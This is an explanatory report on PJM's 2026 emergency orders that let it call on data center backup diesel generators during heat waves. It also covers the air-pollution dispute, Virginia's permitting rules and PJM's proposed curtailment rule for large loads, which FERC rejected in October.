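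PJM would have had a good answer on July 2, because it was short of generation as well as line capacity. The whole region was at EEA 2. By 5:36 p.m. PJM had also called for the generation and demand response that an operator must use before it requests an EEA 3. Losing one more large plant could have pushed reserves below the minimum and led to an EEA 3 in the ordinary way.

PJM's authority is harder to establish for July 3. The region was again at EEA 2, but demand was much lower, about as many plants were broken, and PJM confined its Warning to Dominion. If a line into Virginia had failed that evening, PJM might have had to shed load in Dominion while it had reserves to spare in Ohio and Illinois. With those reserves, it would have had no reason to declare an EEA 3. It would then have had to rely on Wright's bracketed words, "before firm load interruption", and argue that they covered a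 local blackout.

Wright slightly strengthened PJM's case in the Department of Energy extension order he signed that same day. The order quotes Bryson's original request, including the parts about local alerts and limits on key transmission routes, and then adds, "That request was granted." Read literally, this means PJM had held authority over local transmission emergencies since June 30.

But the sentence is in the background to the order, and Wright did not change the clause that grants the authority. Under the next clause, generators must still wind down once the "EEA conditions" are over, which implies that such conditions must exist first. A data center that refused to leave the grid on July 3 would have had a reasonable argument, but by the time it made that argument, Dominion's other customers might have lost power. PJM could have removed the doubt by declaring an EEA 3, but that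 level is meant for a shortage of energy.

### How close PJM came

PJM and the Energy Department both described July 2 as a near miss, in different terms. On July 3, PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, asked Wright in a letter to extend the backup generator order. In that letter, *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33*, Bresler (2026) wrote that PJM had been "close to having to trigger" the Action "if certain system contingencies were to have arisen".

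A contingency is a sudden failure, such as the loss of a line or a large plant. Bresler meant that PJM would have needed the data centers if something else had failed, which did not happen. The Department of Energy left out this qualification when it summarized the letter, and wrote that conditions had "nearly compelled" PJM to use the generators. This wording suggests that the heat and demand alone had almost been enough.

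Bresler's version is more reliable because PJM's operators were the ones watching the grid, and it matches how PJM had planned to use the generators in May. But it is not very reassuring, because several generators had already tripped that afternoon. By 5:36 p.m. PJM had called on every plant and every paying customer in the three zones, and the next step in its transmission procedure was the Action itself, along with a load-shedding warning. Bresler did not name the failures he had in mind or say how likely they were.

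PJM was calmer in public, saying in a statement quoted by the American Public Power Association that there was "always the possibility that challenges will arise" in extreme weather. The association reported that the Action had not been required and that service was not affected.

#### The extension, and the end of the heat wave

Bresler asked that the authority continue through July 6. He forecast peaks of 148,725 MW on Saturday, July 4, and 140,153 MW on Sunday. Both were far below Thursday's demand, but he was concerned that several days of heat would wear down plants and lines and cause more of them to fail.

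Wright signed Order No. 202-26-33A the same day. It took effect at 11:59 p.m., when the first order expired, and ran until 11:59 p.m. on July 7, a day longer than PJM requested. Some accounts, including Micek's, instead give July 6 as the end date, which is the date in PJM's request and in the order for power plants. The extension misstates the Saturday forecast as about 140,000 MW, nearly 9,000 MW too low. The error has no legal effect, but it makes the case for an extension look weaker than the one PJM made.

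On Friday afternoon, PJM issued an alert that it might need demand response again on Saturday in the same three zones. It continued to limit flows across the AP South interface until 10:30 p.m. on July 4. It was also monitoring a geomagnetic storm, which can drive stray currents through long lines and transformers.

Demand came in below forecast, partly because thunderstorms cooled the region and partly because of the holiday weekend. By Sunday the average high was in the upper 80s. PJM called no demand response on either day and issued no more Backup Generator Warnings before the extension expired.

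## How data center operators, utilities, states and environmental groups responded

The data center industry publicly accepted the June 30 order, while environmental groups opposed it because of the diesel exhaust it could produce. PJM never directed a generator to run under the order in early July, so the disagreement was about what could have happened. Some readers had reason to think generators had been ordered to run, because Hale (2026) reported on July 3 in the TechRadar article *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that East Coast data centers had been told to use them.

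Some data centers in Virginia ran diesel generators that month for reasons other than the order, which gave its opponents a better idea of its possible effects.

### Reactions in January and May

On January 29, days after PJM's first order, Wittenberg (2026) wrote in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* that the order could expose communities to dangerous emissions and that Wright had played down the pollution from diesel generators. Inside Climate News reported that environmentalists in Virginia also worried that regulators and residents might not know when the generators were running.

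Alex Fitzsimmons, the acting under secretary of energy, told Inside Climate News that the generators could "stabilize the grid and save costs for American families". The claim about stability is stronger than the one about costs, because a measure that PJM could use only as a last resort, for a few hours, would have little effect on household bills.

The May order drew less argument about principle and more about what to call it. Zhang (2026), in *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*, and a Utility Dive article, *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026), both described it as a power to curtail. On May 18, PJM used paid demand response around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia to relieve local lines. According to the Utility Dive article, PJM also wanted to save the running time of power plants it would need on the two hotter days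 to come.

Environment America Research & Policy Center, a national advocacy group, published a report the same month on data centers' diesel generators. In it, the group questioned whether regulators should let large customers switch to diesel when the grid is under stress. About five weeks later, its Pennsylvania affiliate cited the report to argue against PJM's order.

### Data center operators and utilities in July

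Wittenberg and Storrow reported on July 1 that Aaron Tinjum, vice president of energy at the industry group Data Center Coalition, said data centers in the region would cooperate with PJM and their utilities, "using backup power if directed and where appropriate".

Tinjum's last three words imply more discretion than Wright's order gave generator owners. Unless a generator served a critical need, it had to run when PJM called on it, whether or not its owner thought that was appropriate. Tinjum may only have meant that some sites would be exempt or physically unable to switch. The statement also came from a trade association, which can't commit its members' generators.

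Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, thought data center operators had good reason to cooperate. He called the orders "probably a win-win" in an interview for *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026). Running the generators might cost a data center money, but it would help to avoid outages and the resulting bad publicity. Avoiding bad publicity is probably the stronger reason, because a data center with working generators can keep running through an outage, but it would look bad if it kept drawing from the grid while its neighbors lost their air conditioning at 101°F.

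#### The generators that ran in Ashburn

At least one large operator, Digital Realty, took load off the grid with diesel generators during the heat wave. On July 3, dark smoke rose from its ACC9 data center in Ashburn, Virginia, where the temperature reached 102°F. The company said it had started the generators under a PJM program for reducing demand at peak times, according to Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026).

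This was paid demand response, and Digital Realty had agreed in advance to cut its grid use. Observers could easily have mistaken the smoke for a result of the federal order, because PJM issued its second Backup Generator Warning that evening for the zone that includes Ashburn.

Business Insider reported that other large customers also ran diesel generators, and that data centers make up only about 5% of the customers enrolled in PJM's demand response programs. If they also account for 5% of the megawatts, they had sold PJM roughly 390 MW of demand response. Souder put total data center load at about 11,000 MW, so by this rough estimate most of the region's data center demand was not under contract to respond when PJM issued its Warnings.

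#### The utilities' position

Under the June procedure, utilities only had to relay PJM's instructions and report how much load could move off the grid. They no longer had to disconnect data centers. If a customer had ignored an instruction in July, its utility could have waited for PJM to order load shedding.

Junbo Zhao, a Dartmouth engineering professor who studies power systems, doubted that data centers and grid operators were ready for even this much cooperation. They "don't have dedicated coordination with each other", he told Hoplamazian. PJM had by then given them a channel for one kind of emergency message, much less than the coordination Zhao had in mind. He also said that calling on backup generators was no long-term solution, and that the grid needed more generation and better technology for managing congested lines.

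### Who would have paid

In its January notice to data centers, PJM (2026) quoted Wright's order: "Rate recovery is available" under section 202(c). Rate recovery means collecting a cost through regulated charges. A utility or a power plant can do that, but a data center has no regulated rates, so someone else would have to cover its costs, and neither the January order nor the June order specified who.

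An example with invented prices shows why this could be contentious. If a 50 MW data center near Washington had run on its own generators throughout both July Warnings, a little over five hours in total, it would have produced about 263 megawatt-hours.

- Fuel: about 19,000 gallons of diesel, or $75,000 at an assumed $4 a gallon.
- Saving on the data center's electricity bill: about $21,000, at an assumed fixed rate of $80 per megawatt-hour.
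- Wholesale value of the power it did not draw: about $123,000, at the average Dominion price that FactSet calculated for July 1 to 3.

The data center would have lost about $54,000, not counting wear on the engines. Its electricity supplier would have lost $21,000 in sales but avoided $123,000 in wholesale costs, for a net gain of about $102,000. That gain would have more than covered the data center's loss, but the order had no mechanism for transferring money between the two companies. If the data center's contract passed wholesale prices through to it, the data center would have kept the savings itself and had little reason to object.

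The amounts are small for a site of that size. Operators had more to gain from the principle, because a customer that expects no payment under an emergency order has a reason to sell its flexibility beforehand, as Digital Realty had done. But the order could also reduce PJM's need to buy such help in advance, if the government can call on unpaid generators just before a blackout.

Virginia had a much larger dispute about payment at the same time. Dominion wanted to recover about $1.5 billion in spending on high-voltage lines. The State Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, was deciding whether to spread that cost among all customers or put more of it on data centers, according to a July 21 television report summarized in the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Piedmont News* (2026). The two disputes are related because a shortage of line capacity led PJM to issue both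 Warnings.

### How states regulate the generators

Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) issues the air permits for the largest group of these generators. Wittenberg and Storrow found in DEQ data that the agency had permitted more than 8,000 diesel generators at data centers in recent years.

Federal standards sort diesel engines into tiers by how much they may pollute. Most data center backup units are Tier II, an older standard that engines can usually meet without treating their exhaust. Tier IV engines have catalysts and often filters. Virginia lets data centers run Tier IV units, and Tier II units with pollution controls, for long periods outside emergencies, until they reach the air quality limits in their permits. It restricts Tier II units without those controls to emergencies and to 500 hours, Inside Climate News reported in January.

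If a data center had run its backup generators on PJM's instruction under the federal order, those hours would not have counted toward the 500-hour limit. It could therefore have helped PJM in July without using up hours it might need in an outage.

#### Virginia's changes in 2025 and 2026

DEQ was changing its own rules when the federal orders arrived. In a memo of September 30, 2025, Mike Dowd, the director of its air division, set out a wider definition of the emergencies in which uncontrolled Tier II generators may run. Tyler Demetriou, an attorney with the Southern Environmental Law Center, objected that running the generators longer would proportionally increase local air pollution, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*. DEQ now lists a guidance document on unforeseeable events during planned power outages, which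 suggests that the change was mainly about utility maintenance and would have mattered little in a heat wave.

The other change made new generators much cleaner. Under guidance that took effect on April 9, 2026, DEQ expects diesel generators at data centers to have a catalyst that removes nitrogen oxides, a second catalyst for carbon monoxide and a filter for soot, or equally effective equipment. The guidance also covers emergency generators, according to Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026).

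Larry Zaragoza, who chairs an environmental advisory council in Fairfax County, another center of the industry, told the county's supervisors in March that DEQ's two proposals would reduce both toxic emissions and noise (*State Proposals to Address Diesel Generators Use by Data Centers*, 2026). His claim fits the rule on new equipment better than the wider definition of an emergency, which could only allow the old engines to run for more hours.

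The stricter standard covers only permit applications that DEQ received on or after July 1, 2026, which was coincidentally the first full day of Wright's order. It does not apply to the thousands of generators already in place, or probably to some permitted later, because DEQ was still processing earlier applications. On July 2, for example, DEQ issued a permit to Clean Arc Data Centers in Caroline County, almost certainly for an application received before July 1. Amazon, which has more than 50 entries on DEQ's list of permits, received another on July 7.

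Virginia DEQ had once been prepared to require more information than it received in 2026. The text of a temporary exemption for data centers, set to end on July 31, 2023, required each site to notify DEQ within three hours of shutting down its generators and to calculate the generators' emissions. With a similar rule in 2026, Virginia would have known how much diesel the generators burned on July 3, under PJM's paid programs or otherwise.

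#### Maryland

Maryland was also in the area PJM was worried about on July 2. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, said that backup generators there need air permits but are exempt from the fuller review required for power plants, known as a certificate of public convenience and necessity. The usual justification is that data centers need the generators quickly and will seldom run them. The center suggested that states with such exemptions might want to reconsider them if emergency orders became common.

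One of the more practical criticisms of the order is that a regulator who approves a hundred diesel engines on the assumption that they will almost never run has not considered the effects of running them all at once on the hottest afternoon of the year.

### The air pollution objection

The two pollutants that matter most are nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and react in sunlight to form ozone, and fine soot particles, which pass deep into the lungs and can set off asthma attacks and heart trouble. Both problems are worse on hot, still days, when PJM is most likely to need the generators.

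The table gives a rough idea of the amounts by applying the federal limits for large generators to the same 50 MW site, running for as long as both July Warnings lasted.

| Pollutant | Tier II limit, grams per kilowatt-hour | Tier IV limit, grams per kilowatt-hour | Tier II site, both evenings | Tier IV site, both evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel | 6.4 | 0.86 | 1,700 kg | 230 kg |
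| Soot and other particles | 0.20 | 0.03 | 53 kg | 8 kg |

If PJM had moved 1,000 MW of data centers onto Tier II generators for those hours, the generators could have emitted about 34 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel and one ton of particles. These figures are based on the legal maximums for the engines under test conditions, and many engines run cleaner. The Warnings also fell in the early evening, when less sunlight was left to turn the nitrogen oxides into ozone, but the soot would have been harmful immediately.

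Cancer risk is a weaker argument against running the generators for a few hours, because it comes from breathing exhaust over years. Wittenberg and Storrow wrote that the Environmental Protection Agency classes the emissions as a "possible human carcinogen", though the agency's 2002 assessment of diesel exhaust called it "likely" to cause cancer in people. The risk is relevant to how often data centers run their generators in total, but hardly to two evenings in July.

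#### Who would have breathed it

The exhaust would have been concentrated in Northern Virginia, which has the most data centers and was short of power on both evenings. Backup generators sit beside or on top of the buildings they serve, while power plants usually release their exhaust from tall stacks, often far from houses. State auditors found that a third of Virginia's data centers are within 500 feet of homes or schools. Prince William County had 33 completed data centers and 31 more on the way. Elena Schlossberg, a local campaigner, complained that residents there would spend Independence Day breathing diesel fumes.

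The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group in Virginia, commissioned a study of the gas turbines that power a Vantage Data Centers site in Sterling, in Loudoun County. The group's *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers* reports that some of the worst-affected areas overlap with marginalized communities, who are more vulnerable to air pollution. It adds that diesel generators at other data centers nearby add to the turbines' emissions. The study is mainly about turbines that run all the time, so it shows where the air is already polluted but not how much pollution a few hours of running diesel generators would add.

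DEQ disputed the group's analysis. Its director, Michael Rolband, received an advance copy in March and sent it to seven staff members in less than five minutes, and they began looking for flaws. E&E News obtained the emails and reported on them on July 24, in an article that the Piedmont Environmental Council later summarized. It is normal for a regulator to check an opponent's report quickly for errors. But DEQ had issued the permits in question and the council was campaigning against the industry, so neither was a neutral judge of the health effects.

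#### What the objectors said about the order

PennEnvironment Research & Policy Center, the Pennsylvania affiliate of Environment America, objected to the order before the holiday weekend. MyChesCo's *PJM Data Center Waiver Raises Health Concerns in Heat Wave* (2026) reported that the group's director, David Masur, said people should not have to choose between celebrating outdoors and avoiding diesel fumes. The group described the order as a waiver that let data centers rely on diesel. This overstates what the order allowed, because it did not permit a data center to start its generators until PJM told it to.

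The Center for Progressive Reform wrote on June 30, shortly before Wright signed, that the generators could run with no time restrictions and without the usual environmental protections. It was describing PJM's request, which asked Wright to set environmental limits aside. The order was narrower, though it freed the generators from their emission limits while PJM needed them. The center also wrongly called this the third time that year that backup generation would be "directed to run", since PJM had not used either of its earlier orders.

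### The argument that a few hours of diesel are worth it

The Energy Department argued that power outages would be worse than the order. In its June 30 press release, it put their cost to Americans at $44 billion a year. That figure covers outages of every kind across the country, most of which are not caused by a shortage of power, so it is a poor measure of what the order could have saved. The heat is a stronger argument for the order, because losing air conditioning at more than 100°F can kill people, especially the old and the sick.

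A data center that ran its generators throughout both Warnings would have used only about 1% of the 500 hours that Virginia allows a generator without pollution controls to run in emergencies. A blackout would also have produced diesel exhaust, because hospitals, shops and any data centers that lost power would have started their own generators.

The comparison with a blackout is fair, because PJM could use the order only when load shedding was close. The case for running the generators in an event like the one on July 2 is strong, even counting the harm from their pollution. But the people who breathed the exhaust would still have borne that harm for others' benefit, and no one had offered them anything in return.

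The objectors had a stronger case about the future. The Center for Progressive Reform expected emergency diesel to become "a norm", citing projections of 65 GW of new demand in PJM over the next decade, mostly from data centers. Abe Silverman, a former utility regulator in New Jersey, told Wittenberg and Storrow that the projected load would far exceed what data centers already used. Schlossberg similarly complained to Business Insider about "normalizing" diesel as a way to protect the grid.

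PJM's record up to early July supports only part of that prediction, because PJM was starting to request the authority routinely but not to use it routinely. If PJM did start to run the generators for dozens of hours each summer, the argument based on their short running time would fail, and states would have to treat them as part-time power plants.

### A 24-hour run in Sterling

Two weeks after the heat wave, residents of Sterling experienced a long run of backup generators at Vantage Data Centers. The generators ran for almost 24 hours from July 16 to 17 because of a power failure that did not involve PJM or the Energy Department, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center’s Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* (2026).

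Greg Pirio, who lives nearby, measured 60 decibels at the property line. The county's nighttime limit is 55, and a five-decibel increase means about three times the sound energy. Pirio left home for a relative's house because the fumes hurt to breathe. Smoke from Canadian wildfires had already made the air dangerous on those days, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the diesel generators, but the episode shows how running them briefly can add to other pollution.

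Rolband responded to Pirio's complaint by saying that DEQ had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions" in an emergency under the rules then in force. Virginia therefore could not have intervened even without a federal order, so Wright's order took less power from the state than it appeared to.

Data centers in Loudoun County had also run on backup power for several days in an earlier summer after a substation fire, The BayNet reported. Mike Turner, the county supervisor for Ashburn, called the generators "filthy" in comments to Inside Climate News. He described an inbox full of complaints when they ran for four or five days.

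After the Vantage run, Koran Saines, the supervisor for Sterling, proposed that county staff find ways to regulate backup generators. The county board took up the subject at its July 22 meeting, along with a request from another supervisor, Juli Briskman, to look for ways to halt new data center applications. A county rule could limit the testing, noise and long runs that residents had complained about, but it could not stop a generator that PJM had called on under section 202(c), because the legal protection for owners also covers local environmental law.

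## July to December 2026: later orders and a proposed permanent rule

Wright signed a new order on July 14 that again gave PJM federal authority over backup generators, and he signed another on September 1. PJM did not use either order to move data centers off the grid. Vantage's backup generators ran in Sterling on July 16 and 17, while the July order was in effect, but PJM played no part in that.

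In August, PJM asked FERC to approve a permanent rule for new data centers without their own power supply. In a shortage, these data centers would have had to leave the grid before PJM called on its paid demand response. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9.

### The July 14 order and the second heat wave

PJM's earlier authority lapsed on July 7. On July 13, with more hot weather coming, Bresler asked Wright to renew it. He forecast demand of about 162,700 MW for July 15, close to the July 2 forecast in PJM's June request, and expected to issue an EEA 1. He covered power plants and backup generators in one letter, but PJM had sent two in June.

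Bresler asked for less authority over data centers than Bryson had requested in May and June, leaving out permission to disconnect them and separate authority in local emergencies. Under his request, utilities would take "lawful actions" to carry out the order and help customers start their generators. Wright had already left both powers out of two orders, so PJM had little to gain by asking again.

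Wright signed Order No. 202-26-35 the next day. It took effect at 11:59 p.m. on July 14 and lasted seven days. The Department of Energy's page for the order describes the usual terms for backup generators.

PJM needed much less help than it had two weeks earlier. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) gives a preliminary peak of 159,021 MW for July 15, about 3,700 MW below Bresler's forecast. The table compares the two heat waves.

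| | Early July | Mid-July |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand, including any cuts PJM paid for | 168,158 MW | 159,021 MW |
| Region's highest average temperature | 97°F | 93°F |
| Generation out of service | 18,363 MW at the July 2 peak | Up to 17,707 MW |
| Warnings of possible local load shedding | 68 | 19 |
| Highest alert | EEA 2 | EEA 1 |
| Backup Generator Warnings | 2 | None |
| Generating units that exceeded permit limits | 94 units, for 1,107 hours | 23 units, for 692 hours |

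Nearly as many plants were out of service in mid-July, so the main differences were lower demand and less trouble on the transmission lines. Luck played a part, because smoke from wildfires in Minnesota and Canada spread over the region from July 15 to 17 and was the main reason temperatures were 2 to 7°F below the previous day's forecasts. The smoke also made solar output harder to predict, but PJM had enough power to avoid an EEA 2.

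PJM did use the part of the order that covered power plants. Twenty-three units, with a combined capacity of about 5.47 GW, exceeded their permit limits. They were much larger on average than the units that did so in early July, and each ran above its limits for about 30 hours, compared with 12 hours for the earlier units. Dajewski counted the combined order as a success, but he said one of the challenges was explaining to plant owners when it applied to them.

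### The September 1 order

Wright's next order followed a request from Bryson on September 1, when PJM was already at EEA 1. Bryson expected demand of about 152,000 MW, well below July's levels, but about 15,000 MW of generation was likely to be out of service. PJM also had firm commitments to export power to regions to its south and west, which were hot too.

Cooler weather had reduced power use in the northern part of PJM's region, so more power was flowing south. This added to the strain on the lines carrying it, some of which were reaching their limits. Bryson wrote that PJM was considering canceling some sales between regions and calling paid demand response in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones, as it had in early July.

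He also told Wright that an order would let PJM use Attachment O to "manage transmission constraints". PJM therefore still saw backup generators as a way to relieve overloaded lines, even though the authority Bryson requested depended on an EEA 3, which measures supply. A data center's lawyers could have raised the same objection as in July.

Wright granted the request that day, and the order ran through September 8 (American Public Power Association, 2026). It was his fifth order on backup generators for PJM in 2026, not counting two extensions. Together they had given PJM the authority for about 30 days.

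Souder said on October 15 that PJM had still not used this authority, a statement that covers both later orders. The September order is the last known one for PJM's region, and Attachment O has no effect without an order, so PJM had almost certainly never issued a Backup Generator Action by early December 2026.

### How PJM arrived at a permanent rule

PJM's board was already seeking a longer-term solution before the first of these orders. On January 16, it told PJM's staff to develop a way to curtail new large loads that did not bring their own generation, according to Exelon's *Develop Process to Provide Large Load Customers Flexibility to Connect* (2026). PJM would curtail these loads before calling on customers in its load management program.

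The staff called the idea Connect and Manage. PJM would let data centers connect before there was enough generation to supply them, and would manage the risk by cutting their supply first. In a May 27 presentation, PJM (2026) said it would tell utilities only how many megawatts each area had to cut. The transmission owner would then open a breaker within 10 minutes to disconnect the load. PJM would give no instruction to the data center, and states would be responsible for enforcement.

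On June 10, Horger (2026) presented *PJM Connect & Manage Package Updates*, with changes to which customers the plan covered, what would trigger it and how PJM would calculate the amounts. On June 30, PJM's staff dropped the compulsory cuts. PJM (2026) explained in a summary of the new version that a number of participants had questioned its legal authority to impose them. It now proposed to list large loads in a Large Load Registry and help any that volunteered to cut their use, once states had taken the necessary steps.

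PJM's members voted on the competing plans on June 30, the day Wright signed his order for the first heat wave. According to Aton (2026), in *PJM divided over data center response ahead of key actions*, they rejected the staff's proposals and backed one from the industry group for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud computing networks. That plan, a voluntary registry that could match large loads with new generation, was the only one of about two dozen proposals to win the required supermajority.

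The board overruled the members on July 27 and brought back mandatory curtailment. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that the voluntary plan "would not provide sufficient assurance" of covering the shortage (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). PJM had come close to using backup generators earlier that month, but the reasons Aton quotes from Conboy's letter concern long-term supply and rising costs, so they do not show that the heat wave changed the board's mind.

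### What PJM proposed in August

PJM filed the rule, called the Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS), with FERC on August 13 in docket ER26-3515. Resource adequacy means having enough generation and demand response to meet peak demand. PJM told FERC that it expected peak demand to grow by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for roughly 30 GW.

#### Which customers it covered

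The rule would have applied to new large loads that entered service after June 1, 2027. It defined a large load as a customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one electrical site. PJM would sometimes have combined the demand of affiliated buildings within a mile of each other, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. A developer therefore could not always have avoided the rule by splitting a campus into smaller connections.

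Data centers already on PJM's grid would not have been subject to IRAS, but they would have appeared in the registry. PJM planned to record each large load's location, start date, peak demand, expected growth, backup generation and new sources of supply. Utilities would provide most of the information. State regulators, FERC and the market monitor could see it under confidentiality rules, and PJM would publish only totals.

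#### How a data center could earn an exemption

A new data center could avoid curtailment under IRAS by bringing its own new capacity. For example, a site with a peak demand of 200 MW that brought 150 MW would still have 50 MW subject to curtailment. A data center could combine several sources, and one large power plant could support several data centers, as long as each megawatt counted only once.

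PJM wanted this capacity to be "new and not repackaged". A contract with an existing plant would not qualify, because it would only take power away from other customers. The owners of qualifying plants would generally have to offer their capacity in PJM's auctions for 10 years in a row and accept the resulting price.

The other route to an exemption was the Reliability Backstop Procurement, a one-time purchase of capacity that PJM proposed on July 31. PJM wanted to buy up to 6,831 MW, the amount by which its latest capacity auction had fallen short. Aton put that shortfall at about 60 GW, closer to the deficit PJM's region faces over the next decade. If PJM allocated some of this 6,831 MW to a new data center, IRAS would no longer apply to the part of the data center's demand covered by that capacity.

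#### When PJM would cut their supply

PJM would have added IRAS to its emergency procedures in this order:

1. Use all available generation, and demand response from customers who cut back because prices are high.
2. Cancel power sales and transmission service that PJM has no firm duty to provide.
3. Call on new large loads under IRAS.
4. Call on paid demand response in the load management program, starting with the part available before an emergency.
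5. Continue through the existing emergency steps, with load shedding last.

Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, told FERC that this gave PJM a new step "prior to impacting existing customers". PJM would use it only when reserves were still too low after the first two steps.

PJM would have divided the cuts among zones in proportion to the new large load in each that lacked its own supply. If one zone had 400 MW of uncovered load and another had 200 MW, and PJM needed 300 MW, the first would have to cut 200 MW and the second 100 MW. The local utilities would then reduce their large customers' demand or transfer it to other sources, such as backup generators. The American Public Power Association noted that states could use the registry to identify those customers.

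#### Payment and penalties

Customers that cut their use under IRAS could receive up to half the rate PJM charges power plants that fail to deliver promised capacity. They could accept less, or nothing. States would decide how to raise the money from retail customers.

POWER Magazine's account of the filing mentions no fine for a data center that refused to cut. Utilities and states would probably have enforced the cuts, as in PJM's May design, where the transmission owner could disconnect a data center by opening a breaker.

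Separately, starting with the auction for 2029/2030, PJM would stop buying capacity for growth in large loads, such as data centers, beyond its 2028/2029 forecast unless new supply covered that growth. If large loads grew by 1,000 MW beyond the forecast and brought 400 MW of new capacity, PJM would include only 400 MW of that growth in the auction's demand. It would exclude the other 600 MW even if it never had to call on IRAS that year.

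### How the rule differed from the emergency orders

| | Emergency orders | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Large customers with backup generators, whether new or existing | New large loads of 50 MW or more, for demand that new capacity does not cover |
| Required action | Run backup generators | Draw less from the grid, with or without generators |
| Trigger | Last resort before an EEA 3, or during one | Low reserves after PJM has used available generation and cut non-firm sales |
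| Place in the sequence | After paid demand response | Before load management |
| Authorization | The Energy Secretary, for a few days at a time | FERC, once; PJM's dispatchers then decide when to use it |
| Payment | No price set | Up to half of PJM's penalty rate for power plants |
| Environmental permits | Federal law protects owners who exceed them on PJM's instruction | Permit limits still apply |

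The proposed rule would have moved data centers from near the end of PJM's emergency sequence to near the beginning. On July 2, for example, the first customers paid to cut their use had to do so by 1:30 p.m., four hours before PJM issued its Backup Generator Warning. If the rule had been in force and covered large data centers, PJM would probably have had them off the grid by 1:30 p.m. too. PJM did not release all its demand response until 9:30 p.m., so the data centers might have spent eight hours on their own power.

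That would have made air permits more important. A data center running its diesels under IRAS could not have claimed the protection of section 202(c), and PJM would have called on it before an EEA 2, which is when some permits allow generators to run. A site that could not legally use its generators would have had to shut down computers. In Virginia, this would have mattered less for sites whose generators had good pollution controls, because the state lets those run longer outside emergencies.

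The rule would also not have addressed most of July's problem. It would not have applied to any of the roughly 11,000 MW of data centers that PJM already served. PJM also designed it for regional power shortages, but both July Warnings resulted from limits on the lines into three zones.

### The arguments over the rule

#### Data center companies and voluntary cuts

The hyperscalers' group wanted PJM to match new data centers with new generation through voluntary arrangements. A company that can choose its own mix of power contracts, batteries and computing cuts may be able to help the grid at lower cost than under a rule that treats every site alike. A compulsory rule also makes it harder to promise customers uninterrupted service, unless the data center has generators it can legally run for hours.

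Conboy answered that PJM could not rely on enough companies volunteering. PJM also argued that the rule required little more than the companies had already promised. In March, seven large AI companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their needs and pay its full cost. The pledge is a good answer to objections about bringing new supply but a weaker one to objections about curtailment, because agreeing to buy power does not commit a company to give it up before other customers do.

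#### The market monitor's case for waiting

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, wanted a stricter approach and asked FERC to rule that PJM could add large data centers only when it had enough generation and transmission to serve them reliably. It also argued that PJM was failing to protect reliable and affordable service, according to the New York State Reliability Council (2026).

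FERC denied the complaint on March 23. It found that the monitor had not shown that PJM would violate any legal requirement without the power to refuse large loads, or that PJM's existing rules were unjust (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026).

Under the monitor's approach, PJM would have connected a data center only once it had enough power to serve it, so it would not have had to choose whom to disconnect on a hot afternoon. But a site could have waited years over a shortage that might last only a few hours each summer. PJM's rule would have let that site operate for the rest of the year. The choice depends partly on whether PJM could count on the cuts when it needed them, and the poor results of its paid demand response in 2025 are a reason for doubt.

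#### Consumers and the cost of new supply

PJM consulted consumer advocates while developing the plan, and it argued to FERC in part that the plan would protect other customers from higher bills. When data centers add demand to a capacity auction without adding supply, they raise the price that everyone pays. PJM wrote that other customers "should not be exposed to the price impacts" and proposed leaving uncovered data centers out of the auction.

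In October, the Energy Department pressed for a related protection in a rare filing at FERC. It argued that tracking whether large projects were delayed, reduced or canceled could help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Without such tracking, PJM could buy capacity for a data center that never opened and leave other customers to pay for it.

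One objection to curtailment is that it adds no generating capacity. In *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, Gayed (2026) argued from an investor's point of view that PJM had diagnosed the shortage correctly but chosen the wrong remedy. He noted that only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades had cleared PJM's latest auction, which had a price cap. By contrast, Google had just signed a contract for 890 MW of added output from Constellation's nuclear plants.

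The Google contract is weaker evidence against PJM's plan than Gayed suggests. PJM wanted to encourage data centers to arrange their own new supply, and a contract for added output does that. His objection is stronger for data centers that cannot find new supply, because PJM would have stopped buying capacity for them and might have had to curtail them more often as their numbers grew.

#### Utilities and states

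Exelon, which owns the utilities in the Baltimore and Washington zones, wanted PJM's members to work on ways for large customers to connect flexibly. It pointed out that federal and state officials wanted both faster connections and limits on their cost to others. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, expected FERC's response to the board's plans to affect how much utilities invested and who bore the risks, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*.

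The public power utilities took a clearer position on costs. When their association signed the White House pledge in July, its president, Scott Corwin, said other customers "should not bear the brunt of the costs of serving data centers". This supported the principle behind PJM's plan, but not necessarily compulsory curtailment.

The states' authority was the hardest issue for PJM. States regulate retail service, and most data centers are retail customers. PJM tried to avoid a conflict by telling utilities how many megawatts to cut in each zone and letting states decide how to divide the cuts and fund the payments. At a FERC conference on July 23, commissioners had stressed that states needed to act on several matters, including which large loads to curtail first. Writing about costs four days later, Conboy said that "state action will be essential".

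### FERC's decision of October 9

FERC rejected both IRAS and the rules for bringing new capacity. It found that the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

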